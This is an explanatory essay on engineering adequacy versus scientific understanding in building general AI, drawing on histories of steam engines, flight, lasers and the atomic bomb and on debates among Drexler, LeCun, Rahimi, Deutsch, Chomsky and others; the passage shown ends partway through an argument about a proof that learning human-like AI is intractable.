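# Engineering Adequacy and Scientific Understanding in Building General AI

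## What does "good enough without being understood" mean?

Engineers often build things that work before anyone can fully explain why. Large language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind chatbots, write programs and answer questions in law or chemistry, but the companies that train them cannot derive that behaviour from an established theory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-commissioned review of the evidence by Yoshua Bengio and 91 co-authors, says that how and why models acquire new abilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers" (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*). People disagree about whether developers can build general AI, meaning systems that match skilled people across most kinds of intellectual work, without fully understanding why it works, and whether anyone can make it safe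 without that understanding.

A system has *engineering adequacy* if it performs well enough for its purpose under stated conditions, whether or not anyone can explain why. *Scientific understanding* is a tested account of why a system behaves as it does, which must also predict its behaviour in untried conditions.

### The bridge cable

K. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, made the case for adequacy in a 1986 book, reissued as *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006). Its third chapter uses the example of a suspension bridge. The designer does not need to know the exact stress in a cable or the exact stress at which it would snap, because the bridge stands as long as the cable's stress stays below its breaking point.

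Write S for the load on a part, R for its strength and C for the conditions it will meet. Adequacy then comes down to a single inequality:

S < R under C

C is the *operating range*, the set of conditions the system was designed or tested for, such as certain levels of traffic, wind and temperature.

Measurements can show that a cable's strength exceeds its load without giving the exact value of either. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that instruments measure the load as 400 units, give or take 40, and the strength as 900, give or take 90. The load is then at most 440 and the strength at least 810, so the cable holds.

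An exact universal law is harder to establish. Measurements can't prove that a wire stretches in exact proportion to the force on it, because every measurement has some error, and a rival law with a tiny extra term would always fit within that error. Drexler takes this point from the philosopher Karl Popper. The law also covers wires that nobody has measured, and David Hume showed in the eighteenth century that no number of observations logically proves a general rule. So an engineering result can be more certain than the theory behind it, and can still hold after that theory is replaced. Spaceflight planners still use Newton's account of gravity, although Einstein's has replaced it, because Newton's is simpler and accurate enough.

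Drexler's contrast is a little too simple. "S < R under C" is also a general statement, since it covers every lorry that will cross the bridge for decades, so Hume's problem applies to it too. But the bridge designer can rank cases by weight. A cable that holds the heaviest convoy will hold a bicycle, so one severe test covers many milder, untested cases. To rely on that ranking, the designer has to know, for instance, that stress rises with weight and how fast rust weakens a cable.

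Drexler's example of Leonardo da Vinci shows what happens when such knowledge is missing. Leonardo's gears and bearings were sound because geometry and the laws of leverage were enough to design them. His flying machines could never have worked as he described them. Without a science of aerodynamics, he could not calculate the forces on a wing, so he could not put an upper limit on S. An engineer can do without an exact theory but still needs to know enough to identify the hard test.

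### What makes a design predictable

Drexler returned to the subject in *Radical Abundance* (2013). In an extract on the website Farnam Street, he writes that when predictions may be off by as much as 10 percent and nobody knows why, a scientist has a puzzle to solve, but an engineer can "add a 50 percent margin of safety, and move on."

If the predicted load is 100 and the prediction is off by at most 10 percent, the true load is at most 110. A part designed to bear 150 can carry that load, even if it is 10 percent weaker than estimated and can bear only 135. The gap between strength and load is the *safety margin*. Engineers often express it as a *factor of safety*, the strength of a part divided by the greatest load they expect it to bear. They don't need to know what causes the error, but they do need to know how large it could be, because a 50 percent margin is not enough if the true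 load is three times the prediction.

Margins are one of three things that, on Drexler's account, make a whole system predictable:

- well-understood parts with predictable local interactions, where the predictions may come from calculation or simply from testing;
- design margins and controlled dynamics, which limit the effect of imprecision and changing conditions;
- modular organisation, which lets engineers calculate and test each piece by itself and insulates the pieces from one another.

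With these, engineers can design systems "beyond their full comprehension", a phrase of Drexler's quoted in Farnam Street's *The Difference Between Science And Engineering*.

Drexler contrasts such designs with the weather, the folding of certain proteins and the packing of molecules into crystals, which have long been hard to predict. These all arise from spontaneous processes, such as atmospheric dynamics, evolution or crystallisation, and nobody designed them to be predictable. He adds that engineers try to avoid the unknown when they design something, so the fewer experiments a design needs, the better. AI development is unusual engineering by that standard, because it relies heavily on experiments.

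### Rules, mechanisms and theories

Understanding comes in degrees, as Boyle's law illustrates. In the seventeenth century Robert Boyle reported that if you halve the volume of a gas at constant temperature, its pressure doubles. That is an *empirical rule*, a regularity found by measurement and used for prediction without being derived from anything deeper. The *mechanism*, which came later, is that gas consists of molecules that strike the walls of the container, and in half the space they strike twice as often. Physicists can use a *general theory*, statistical mechanics, to derive the behaviour of gases and much else from a few principles, and to work out where Boyle's law fails, for example in a very dense gas. Someone who has only the rule has engineering adequacy within the range of the measurements, but no good way of knowing whether the rule holds outside it.

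AI has some of each. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the state of the theory of neural networks, the kind of program on which current AI rests. The field's best-known empirical rules are *scaling laws*. Within a family of networks, the prediction error on test data falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as developers add computing power, data or network size. The paper says "we still do not know" why the curve is a power law or what determines its steepness. No existing framework can reliably predict the steepness in advance across realistic settings.

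Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* take trained networks apart to find the internal features and circuits that produce a given behaviour. They have found many striking mechanisms, but Simon and colleagues call the work largely qualitative and more dependent on human judgement than on compact laws. Only parts of a general theory exist. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, such as those with every nonlinear step removed, and they can analyse networks of infinite width. Simon and colleagues expect these parts to grow into a "learning mechanics" that would relate to interpretability as physics does to biology, and they expect that extending it to large language models will take considerable time.

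Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, classifies theories of AI by subject instead of depth. In an interview with Karen Emslie for the Communications of the ACM article *Do We Need A Theory of AI?*, published in 2024 or earlier, he said he wants a definitional theory of what it means for a system to be intelligent, a design theory of which architectures and mechanisms produce intelligent systems, and a "survival/robustness" theory of how such a system can operate successfully in a dangerous and open world. He said the field had some definitional and design theories but lacked a theory of robustness.

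The physicist Adriano Barra had a different complaint in the same article, that designers waste time and electricity choosing the number of neurons in each layer by trial and error. A company with enough money can accept that cost, but it is much less clear that money makes up for the gap Dietterich described. Even learning mechanics may not fill that gap soon. S < R is a claim about the worst case, and Simon and colleagues say the research behind learning mechanics favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over worst-case guarantees.

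### How training makes a general model

A *general model* is an AI model that developers train on broad data and that people use for many kinds of task. To make one, a developer first chooses a network: a long chain of simple mathematical operations, f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for the adjustable numbers, or parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. Next come the data, which for a language model means trillions of fragments of text, and a *loss* L(θ), a single number for how badly the network does on those data, for example at guessing the next fragment. The parameters start out random. A computer then works out in which direction a small change to the parameters would lower the loss fastest, takes a step that way, and repeats this a great many times:

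θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises most steeply, and η sets the size of the step. *Post-training* then refines the model for particular tasks, and developers increasingly look for improvements at this stage, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Nobody writes the part of the network that does arithmetic. Training keeps whatever settings lower the loss, and those settings produce the behaviour. The method is attractive because some functions are hard to write by hand. Simon and colleagues invite the reader to try writing one that tells dogs from cats by their pixels, and say this difficulty is why people invented deep learning.

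Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that advanced AI built this way would be catastrophic, compare the developer's role to that of natural selection in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Drexler rejects much of the comparison in *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026. He argues that evolution favoured organisms that kept themselves alive, whereas training favours parameters that do well at tasks people chose, which is more like breeding domestic animals. They disagree about what drives such a system will have, but both sides accept that selection shaped its behaviour and that nobody designed it part by part. Breeding is a fair comparison for how much control this gives developers. Breeders got cows that give far more milk without having to know how a cow makes it, but those cows also cannot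 manage without people.

A general model does poorly on Drexler's three sources of predictability. Researchers understand its smallest parts well, since each is a bit of arithmetic, and they can record every parameter and intermediate value. Simon and colleagues say that the obstacle is complexity, not opacity. But meteorologists also understand the physics of a small parcel of air very well, and the weather still surprises them. The larger features and circuits would help to predict behaviour, but researchers have mapped only some of them.

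Modularity inside a network is also in doubt. Interpretability researchers often assume that a function is located in a particular part of the network and that complex behaviour is built from simpler sub-mechanisms. Simon and colleagues say both assumptions still need a mathematical account of when they hold. Developers can add modularity from outside by giving separate models separate duties, but that does not make any of the models easier to predict.

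Margins are the worst problem. A margin is the distance between load and strength, so both have to be measured on the same scale, and nobody has such a scale for the requests people send to a language model. The loss is not such a scale, because it is an average, and a model with an excellent average can still fail badly on a rare input. The requests also don't follow a clear order from mild to severe. According to heise's account of the safety report, general-purpose models in early 2026 could excel in complex contexts and still fail at simple tasks such as counting objects.

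### Ability and safety

None of this prevents a model from working. Drexler's three sources let engineers predict what a system will do before they build it, but a developer who already has the system can try it out. Another passage of *Radical Abundance*, collected in Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes*, explains why that may be enough. A design has the logical form "there exists a system", so one working example proves it, whereas a universal theory has the form "for all systems" and one counterexample refutes it.

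One example is enough to prove that a machine can do something. If one model does the work of a skilled programmer, then a machine can do that work, no matter how many earlier models failed. But proving that something is possible doesn't establish when it will happen. The economist Robin Hanson made this objection to Drexler's nanotechnology in *My Critique Of Drexler*, arguing that something physics permits could still be centuries away.

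Safety has a more demanding form. With d for a design and c for a situation, the claim is:

there exists a design d such that, for every situation c in C, S(d, c) < R(d, c)

The "for every" makes this standard hard to meet. A model that writes a bad program one time in ten is still useful, because someone can throw the bad one away, but a model that helps a stranger build a weapon one time in a million may not be acceptable. For a general model, C includes nearly anything anyone might ask. A bridge must also satisfy a "for every" requirement, but its designer can rely on C having known limits and on severe tests standing in for mild ones. The designer of a general model can rely on neither.

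In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler argues that the burden of proof favours him, because people who regard dangerous autonomy as inevitable must defend a claim about all sufficiently capable AI, whereas he needs only some architecture that stays bounded and steerable. This is a sound reply to the claim of inevitability, but it concerns only whether a safe design exists. Someone still has to show that a particular design behaves well in every situation it will meet. The existence of a safe design is also weak evidence that the one a company decides to sell will be safe.

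Whether developers can reach general ability without a theory of intelligence is therefore a separate question from whether anyone can assure safety without one. A working system would answer the first question. A good record so far would be some evidence of the system's safety, but it would cover only situations that somebody had already tried.

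## Did earlier machines work before science explained them?

People who expect developers to reach general AI without a theory often cite history, arguing that engineers built steam engines and aeroplanes before scientists explained them. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, made this argument during a dispute in December 2017.

Ali Rahimi of Google won an award with Benjamin Recht at NIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and used the acceptance speech to tell the audience that their field had become alchemy, because people built systems out of techniques they couldn't explain. He meant the word partly as praise. In remarks published in Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, he credited alchemists with metallurgy, dyes and glass-making, but said they also believed they could turn base metals into gold.

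LeCun's reply, *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called this insulting and wrong. He argued that practice has almost always come before theory: the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory, and the computer before computer science. Theorists, he said, prefer simple problems and take on complicated ones only once they have practical importance. He also complained that researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks worked, because nobody could offer a theoretical guarantee that training would converge.

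But Rahimi hadn't asked anyone to give up methods that lacked a theory. In *Response to Yann LeCun* he agreed that alchemical work speeds up the field, and wrote that "Math for math's sake won't help." He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that a newcomer could learn from. He and Recht explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that they were mainly asking for better experiments, controlled like a physicist's, instead of trying things until a benchmark score went up.

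In their talk, they described a network that stopped working after a small change in how the software rounded numbers, and they took this as a sign that training is unstable. A colleague later found an ordinary bug. The change had rounded one setting from 0.999 to 1, which made the program divide by zero. In 2018 Rahimi and several colleagues proposed finding out what matters in an algorithm by deleting its parts one at a time and checking whether the rest still works. According to Live Science, many algorithms work better with some of their features removed.

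Rahimi also said that alchemy was fine for a photo-sharing service, but that people were now building systems that govern health care and civil debate, and he wanted those to rest on verifiable knowledge. LeCun did not address that point, and his examples are all about whether a machine works.

### Steam

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth, installed an engine near Birmingham in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. Steam at just above atmospheric pressure filled a cylinder under a piston. A jet of cold water condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down. The piston pulled down one end of a pivoted beam, and the other end lifted the pump rod. The engine had a cylinder 21 inches across, made 14 strokes a minute and produced about six horsepower.

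Air pressure did nearly all the pushing in Newcomen's engine, so the design makes sense only to someone who knows that air has pressure. Galileo, Torricelli and Pascal had established that in the seventeenth century. Von Guericke, Huygens and Papin then looked for ways to use that pressure to do work, and in 1690 Papin published a design for a piston in a cylinder that used condensing steam to make a vacuum. The historian Eugene Ferguson calls this line of ideas "an indispensable prerequisite" of Newcomen's engine in his 1963 article *The Origins of the Steam Engine*.

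Ferguson could not prove that Newcomen had read any of the earlier science. No record survives of Newcomen's education or of where he got his ideas, and one contemporary attributed almost every improvement to chance. Another, the Swedish engineer Marten Triewald, reported that the jet of cold water began as a leak. Cooling water got into the cylinder by accident, the steam condensed at once, and the piston came down so hard that it smashed the cylinder's bottom and the boiler's lid. The story may be true, but a leak could only improve an engine that already had a piston and condensing steam. The earlier science, unlike the leak, explains why anyone had built such an engine.

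For the next hundred years, engineers improved the engine through measurement and mechanical skill. John Smeaton varied its proportions methodically until he found the best ones. James Watt, who had been repairing a model Newcomen engine for the University of Glasgow, saw in 1765 that he could save heat by condensing the steam in a separate vessel. His engines got twice as much work from their fuel as the best Newcomen engines.

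None of this settled how much better an engine could get. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot, in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*, complained that attempts to improve steam engines were "still directed almost by chance." He asked whether there was a limit on how good any design could be, and whether air or alcohol vapour might work better than steam. Trial and error can't answer either question, because there is always another design or vapour to try.

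Carnot's argument starts from an ideal engine that can run in both directions. Forwards, it carries heat from a furnace to something cold and produces work. Backwards, it uses the same amount of work to carry the heat back. If another engine could get more work from the same heat between the same two temperatures, part of that work could drive the ideal engine backwards and return all the heat to the furnace. Some work would be left over, and the cycle could repeat forever. Carnot assumed that nobody can get work from nothing, so he concluded that no engine can beat the ideal one. The most work an engine can get from a given amount of heat therefore depends only on the two temperatures, whatever fluid it uses.

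He got there from a false premise. Carnot thought of heat as a substance that passes through the engine without any of it being used up. Salvi and Schettino point out that he nonetheless arrived at the substance of what is now the second law of thermodynamics. Rudolf Clausius later used Carnot's principle to define entropy and state the law properly, as *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) explains, and Ferguson dates a clear understanding of the steam engine to around 1860. In modern form the limit is:

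largest share of heat that can become work = 1 − T_cold / T_hot

The temperatures are in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. An engine running between steam at 100 °C (373 K) and cool water at 20 °C (293 K) can turn at most 21 percent of its heat into work, however well it is built. Raising the hot end to 500 °C raises the limit to 62 percent. An engineer who knows this will try to build a hotter engine instead of spending years on alcohol vapour.

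Rudolf Diesel used the theory in that way. As a student in Munich, he learned from Carl von Linde's lectures how little of its energy a steam engine used, and according to the biography *Rudolf Diesel*, he resolved to build an engine close to Carnot's ideal. He never reached the ideal, as Scientific American's *Rudolf Diesel and his Rational Engine* records. But his first engine was already twice as efficient as a steam engine, and the Technical University of Munich attributes it to years of trial and error. Thermodynamics had shown him how much room there was for improvement, but he still needed to do the testing.

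LeCun is therefore right that the steam engine came before thermodynamics, but it came after the science of air pressure. Similarly, James Clerk Maxwell predicted radio waves in the 1860s and Heinrich Hertz produced them in the 1880s, before anyone sent messages with them. Claude Shannon's information theory followed in 1948 and gave engineers a limit like Carnot's, the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry messages with almost no errors. The computer is a weak example for LeCun, because Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, about a decade before engineers built electronic ones that stored their programs. The telescope is a better example, because Dutch spectacle-makers had it by 1608 and Johannes Kepler published his explanation of its lenses in 1611.

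### Flight

Drexler says Leonardo's flying machines failed because there was no science of aerodynamics. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the Nobel Prize's introduction to the work of the economic historian Joel Mokyr and his fellow laureates, instead uses Leonardo's helicopter as an example of a brilliant idea that stays on the drawing board for lack of practical, technical and commercial knowledge.

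A formula that nineteenth-century engineers worked out for ships' propellers helps to decide between them. The least power P that can hold a weight W in the air under a rotor is:

P = W^(3/2) / √(2ρA)

Here ρ is the density of air and A is the area the rotor sweeps. A machine and pilot of 150 kilograms under a rotor ten metres across need at least 4 kilowatts, but a fit person can sustain only a few hundred watts. Better craftsmen could not have closed a more than tenfold gap, so Drexler has the better explanation of the helicopter. The shortage of builders may well have been the problem for some of Leonardo's other drawings. Ferguson mentions that Leonardo sketched the arch head, the curved beam end that kept the rods of Newcomen's engine moving straight up and down. Newcomen, who could hardly have seen the notebooks, arrived at it independently two centuries later, and it worked well.

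Wilbur and Orville Wright had no theory from which they could calculate a wing's lift from its shape. They had an empirical rule:

lift = k × S × V² × C

S is the wing's area, V its speed through the air, C a number that depends on its shape and angle, and k a constant for the pressure of moving air. The values of C came from tables by the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal. The brothers' 1901 glider lifted far less than the rule predicted. Back in Ohio, they built a wooden wind tunnel about six feet long and measured the lift and drag of well over a hundred small model wings. They also worked out that k should be about 0.0033. The accepted value of 0.005, which went back to Smeaton, who had also tuned Newcomen's engine, overstated lift by half. They used their own tables to design the successful glider of 1902 and the powered aeroplane of 1903, including its propellers, which they treated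 as rotating wings.

LeCun can fairly cite the aeroplane as an example, since the Wrights flew it before anyone had a usable theory of wings. But their tests in a wooden wind tunnel look very like the simple, controlled experiments Rahimi was asking for.

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian, made this way of working central to his 1990 book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. In one of its cases, engineers who lacked the theory they needed to design propellers used "parameter variation", which means systematically changing a design's features and recording how it performs. Vincenti rejected the idea that engineering is only applied science, as Joe Corn recounts in *Walter G. Vincenti* (2026). In an earlier book, he and Nathan Rosenberg described how the builders of the Britannia Bridge in Wales measured the behaviour of thin-walled iron tubes under load. The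 builders' results later helped the designers of metal aircraft.

Knowledge of this kind can carry over to new cases, but it is hard to tell in advance how widely it will apply. In 1928 American government engineers showed in a wind tunnel that a new engine cover cut drag dramatically. The cover worked very well on two fast aircraft, but according to NASA's *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling*, it would have worked much less well on a Stinson.

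A theory lets engineers calculate cases they haven't measured. British researchers before 1918 got stuck seeking one that would cover a wing at every angle, including the steep angles at which it stalls. At Göttingen in Germany, Ludwig Prandtl settled for approximations, which the magazine Flying described as a makeshift but usable bridge between the ideal and the real. A designer could use Prandtl's theory to calculate, without building a longer wing, that doubling the span at the same weight and speed cuts the drag from producing lift by three quarters.

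Such predictions still need checking. Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, describes one he tested himself. In 1946 Allen Puckett calculated that a triangular wing flying at one and a half times the speed of sound would have much less drag if its thickest part lay well forward. Vincenti's group tested a wing of this design and an ordinary triangular wing in a supersonic wind tunnel, and Puckett's design had higher drag. His theory had left out friction. To find the source of the friction, the group coated the wings with a liquid that dries faster under turbulent air. Smooth flow covered about three quarters of the ordinary wing but only a quarter of Puckett's. The pressure pattern that reduced the drag Puckett had calculated also made the air turbulent, which increased the drag from friction.

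### Machines that began as theory

Some technologies did start from theory, and the laser is the clearest case. In 1917 Albert Einstein worked out that light of the right colour can make an energised atom give off more of the same light. Atoms in the lower energy state absorb that light, however, so a beam grows only if more atoms are in the upper state than in the lower one. For a material at temperature T, the ratio of the two numbers is roughly:

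N_upper / N_lower = e^(−E/kT)

E is the energy gap between the states and k is Boltzmann's constant. The ratio stays below 1 at every temperature, so nobody could have got a stronger beam by heating one material after another. Charles Townes and his colleagues found a way round this for microwaves in 1954. He and Arthur Schawlow explained in 1958 how to do it with light, and Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960. Maiman used ruby, which a published measurement seemed to rule out. He repeated the measurement and found that the published figure was wrong.

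The atomic bomb is the other standard example. Early in 1940, a little over a year after the discovery that uranium atoms can split, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a modest quantity of one rare form of uranium would explode. Nobody had yet separated enough of it to test this. Their estimate of the quantity was much too low, but their conclusion was right, and the United States built enormous factories based largely on calculations like theirs. In 1945 the physicists trusted the uranium bomb enough to let the military use it without a full test. They were less sure of the more complicated plutonium design, so they tested it in New Mexico first.

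Trial and error works poorly for both machines because they offer so little partial success to build on. Half the uranium needed for a bomb produces no nuclear explosion, whereas a poor steam engine still pumps some water, and its owner can try to improve it. AI has so far been more like the steam engine, because its scaling laws are smooth and weaker models have been useful enough to fund stronger ones. This supports LeCun's view, unless some part of general ability turns out to have a threshold.

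Another weakness of his list is that it contains only machines that worked. People also spent centuries trying to make gold and build perpetual motion machines, and according to the Nobel Prize account, someone with the right theory would have known that both efforts were futile. Mokyr argues that inventors before the Industrial Revolution mostly knew that something worked but not why, so they found it hard to build on one another's discoveries, and economic growth kept petering out. His evidence is about whole economies over centuries, so it can't be applied directly to a few companies that run vast numbers of experiments. It does suggest that builders without a theory risk getting stuck and may be slow to notice it.

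### When failures were cheap

Failure was also tolerable for the inventors on LeCun's list. If Triewald's story is right, Newcomen wrecked only a cylinder and the lid of a small boiler in discovering his great improvement. The Wrights flew their gliders over sand dunes and repaired them after crashes. A failure was obvious, did its damage in one place and left wreckage to examine. But steam boilers kept killing people long after engineers knew how to build working engines.

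People have sometimes made things safer without a theory. In the 1840s the Hungarian physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died in hospital if the doctors washed their hands. He didn't know about bacteria, and the Nobel Prize account suggests that his ideas might have caught on sooner if he had. He could still tell that handwashing worked, because deaths on the maternity wards were common enough to count before and after. AI developers can do the same for harms that happen often, such as bad medical advice, but not for a disaster that hasn't happened yet and would be unacceptable even once.

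## Does general AI require a theory of intelligence?

Several scientists and philosophers have argued that nobody will build a general AI before working out what intelligence is. Newcomen built his steam engine without thermodynamics, but they consider intelligence a harder kind of problem. Most of them made this case before large language models existed, when they expected programmers to write an AI's program by hand. Some later critics argue that training can't work either.

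### Copying a brain

In the fifth chapter of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that programming AI "will require new science", because a programmer has to write down the steps of a process and nobody knew the steps of thought. By contrast, he thought engineers could plan nanotechnology, the subject of most of the book, with the physics they already had. But he argued in the same chapter that engineers could also build AI by copying the brain's neural structure in hardware, which would require no insight into thought, just as a photocopier can copy a page without reading it.

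The designers of the photocopier could ignore the chemistry of the paper because they knew that everything a reader needs is in the marks on the page. Someone copying a brain also has to know what to ignore. Thought might depend only on which neurons connect and how strongly, or also on the chemistry inside each cell. In 1986, biologists published a wiring diagram of a roundworm with only 302 neurons. Three decades later, nobody could reproduce the worm's behaviour from the diagram, partly because it doesn't show how strongly each connection acts. Drexler's exception still holds, because the new science needed to copy a brain is a science of neurons, which researchers can test a few cells at a time, rather than a theory of intelligence.

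Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft who also founded a brain research institute, was less hopeful. He and the computer scientist Mark Greaves wrote *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) to dispute the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that machines would far surpass human intelligence by 2045. *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, a summary by the research group AI Impacts, lays out their argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and that software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from some way of duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of these by 2045. Their main reason was a "complexity brake": in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's neural structure "is getting harder as we learn more." If so, exponential growth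 in computing power won't make understanding grow exponentially too.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that Allen had exaggerated how much there is to understand. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, but it is so repetitive that he thought it would compress to about 50 million, with roughly half describing the brain. The brain's design can't contain more information than the genome that produces it, so its enormous number of connections must come from a few patterns repeated many times, and from learning.

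Kurzweil's numbers limit the length of the recipe, but a short recipe can still be very hard to read. Nobody can tell what a stretch of DNA does from its size in bytes. The numbers are better evidence that a fairly short set of instructions plus a great deal of experience can produce intelligence. Developers of language models similarly combine a short training program with an enormous amount of text.

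Others thought Allen was wrong to make understanding a requirement. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. A participant in the forum thread *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* complained that Allen concentrated too much on replicating human intelligence. Allen's example was a program that could infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance, and the participant guessed that by the time AI could do that, "Strong AI" would probably not be far off. Language models now make such inferences routinely. Allen and Greaves may well have been right about how slowly neuroscience would progress, but developers did not have to wait for it because they built them from scratch, by training.

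Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make the stronger claim that general AI is mathematically impossible. They argue that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, and that they live in open-ended environments that are "non-ergodic", meaning roughly that even a very long record of the past doesn't settle into averages that hold for the future. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied to an earlier book of theirs that they had shown only a practical impossibility with current mathematics, not a logical one. The argument also has a gap, because people cope with open-ended environments without an accurate model of them or of one another. If people can manage with rough predictions and frequent corrections, Landgrebe and Smith need a separate reason why a machine could not.

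### Programs nobody could write

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, is certain that general AI is possible. In his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012), he argues that a universal computer can simulate any physical process and that the brain is a physical process. Landgrebe and Smith reject this principle too. But Deutsch also thinks nobody can program a general AI without first explaining how minds create new explanations.

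One of Deutsch's examples is a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The customer can specify the output for every input, so the programmer knows what to write and how to test it. Suppose the customer instead wants a new theory of dark matter. Nobody can specify the right output in advance, because anyone who could would already have the theory. He concludes that programmers need a philosophical account of creativity, and that expecting general AI to appear without one is like expecting skyscrapers to fly if they are tall enough.

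Deutsch is right that nobody can specify a discovery in advance. But he also assumes that programmers must explain whatever they can't specify, and training removes that need because a developer only needs a way to score the output. Checking a mathematical proof is far easier than finding one, so a developer can reward a model for correct proofs without knowing how to find them. Deutsch could answer that no program can check a theory of dark matter this way, since that takes telescopes and years of argument. That is a good reason to expect slower progress in fields where checking is slow or expensive, but it doesn't show that developers need a theory of creativity.

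Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in a 2008 blog post, *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*. He was annoyed by people who admired neural networks for solving problems in ways nobody understood. According to the summary in MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, he held that real progress requires people to truly understand what they are trying to make. A commenter, buybuydandavis, disagreed: "You can build things you don't understand." The commenter wrote that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that nobody understands and that outperform other methods. A few months earlier, a neural network had won ImageNet, the main image recognition contest, by a wide margin.

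The commenter was right about building AI, and Yudkowsky now accepts much of this. He and Soares write in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, another online supplement to their book, that the field has advanced by "growing" AIs, while attempts to understand intelligence led to years of dead ends. They still believe that people can understand intelligence in principle, and their best evidence is how widely human abilities carry over. Bees build hives but cannot build dams, whereas humans with much the same genes first chipped handaxes and later designed nuclear reactors. Some general pattern must explain this. This is a reasonable argument for a future science of intelligence, but it also helps explain why training works without one. If there is a general pattern, a search that rewards success can find it even if nobody running the search knows what the pattern is.

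### Prediction without explanation

The linguist Noam Chomsky objects that a statistical system can succeed without teaching people anything. At a 2011 symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he criticised researchers for treating a model's close match to a mass of unanalysed data as success. By that standard, he said, physicists could have given up idealised experiments, filmed what happened outside the window and tried to predict what would happen next.

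Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, replied in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He noted that search engines, speech recognition and machine translation all ran on trained statistical models, and argued that such engineering success is evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right. In 1957 Chomsky had written that any statistical model must assign equally low probability to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse, since neither had ever occurred in English. Norvig cited a fairly simple model, later trained by Fernando Pereira, that sorted words into classes and made the grammatical version about 200,000 times more probable.

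Pereira's model disproves what Chomsky said about statistical models, but it does not explain why English has the grammar it has. *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (van Rooij and Guest, 2026) likens a language model that predicts human behavior to a tide table. Tide tables, like Boyle's law, gave good predictions long before anyone could explain why they worked.

A model can still help test an explanation. In 2023 Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in the New York Times that systems like ChatGPT could learn humanly possible and impossible languages with equal ease. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training small models on altered versions of English, some with scrambled word order and some with rules that depended on counting words. The models learned these less well than ordinary English. In *Naturalistic Computational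 Cognitive Science* (2025), Carvalho and Lampinen argue that psychologists should use richer, more natural tasks and models of this kind to build theories that generalise. Lampinen adds in *What cognitive science can learn from AI* that the best solution to a toy problem may not be the best one at scale, and warns researchers against "setting your own homework" by inventing toy problems that suit their theories.

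Chomsky is right that prediction isn't explanation. But his argument is about what counts as science, and it gives no reason to think that engineers must explain intelligence before they can build it. Sailors used tide tables to avoid sandbanks for centuries before Newton explained the tides.

### The intractability theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more formal argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they have proved that making human-like AI by learning from data is *intractable*, meaning that no method can do it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. If the size n goes from 10 to 100, a method that takes n³ steps takes a thousand times longer, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps takes about 10²⁷ times longer.

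They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and free use of any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. Ingenia can draw as many examples as time allows from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n binary digits, with a behaviour b that a human might show in it. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the human-like ones for situation s. Ingenia has to find an algorithm A, no longer than some limit K, for which:

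Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the success rate of a random guess. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 are human-like, guessing works 1 percent of the time, and A has to do only slightly better than that. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than a fixed power of n. Ingenia only has to succeed with non-negligible probability. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

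Van Rooij and colleagues use another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, to show that it is intractable. The problem gives examples of inputs x with labels y that are either 0 or 1, and guarantees that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most a given size predicts the label every time, or no program of that size does noticeably better than chance. The task is to say which. They cite a 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara that this is intractable, even though the two cases are so far apart. Like most such results, the proof depends on an assumption close to P ≠ NP, which nearly all experts believe and nobody has proved.

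Now suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning did exist. Anyone could then use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give the method examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour.
2. Test the algorithm it produces on new examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the most accurate algorithm.
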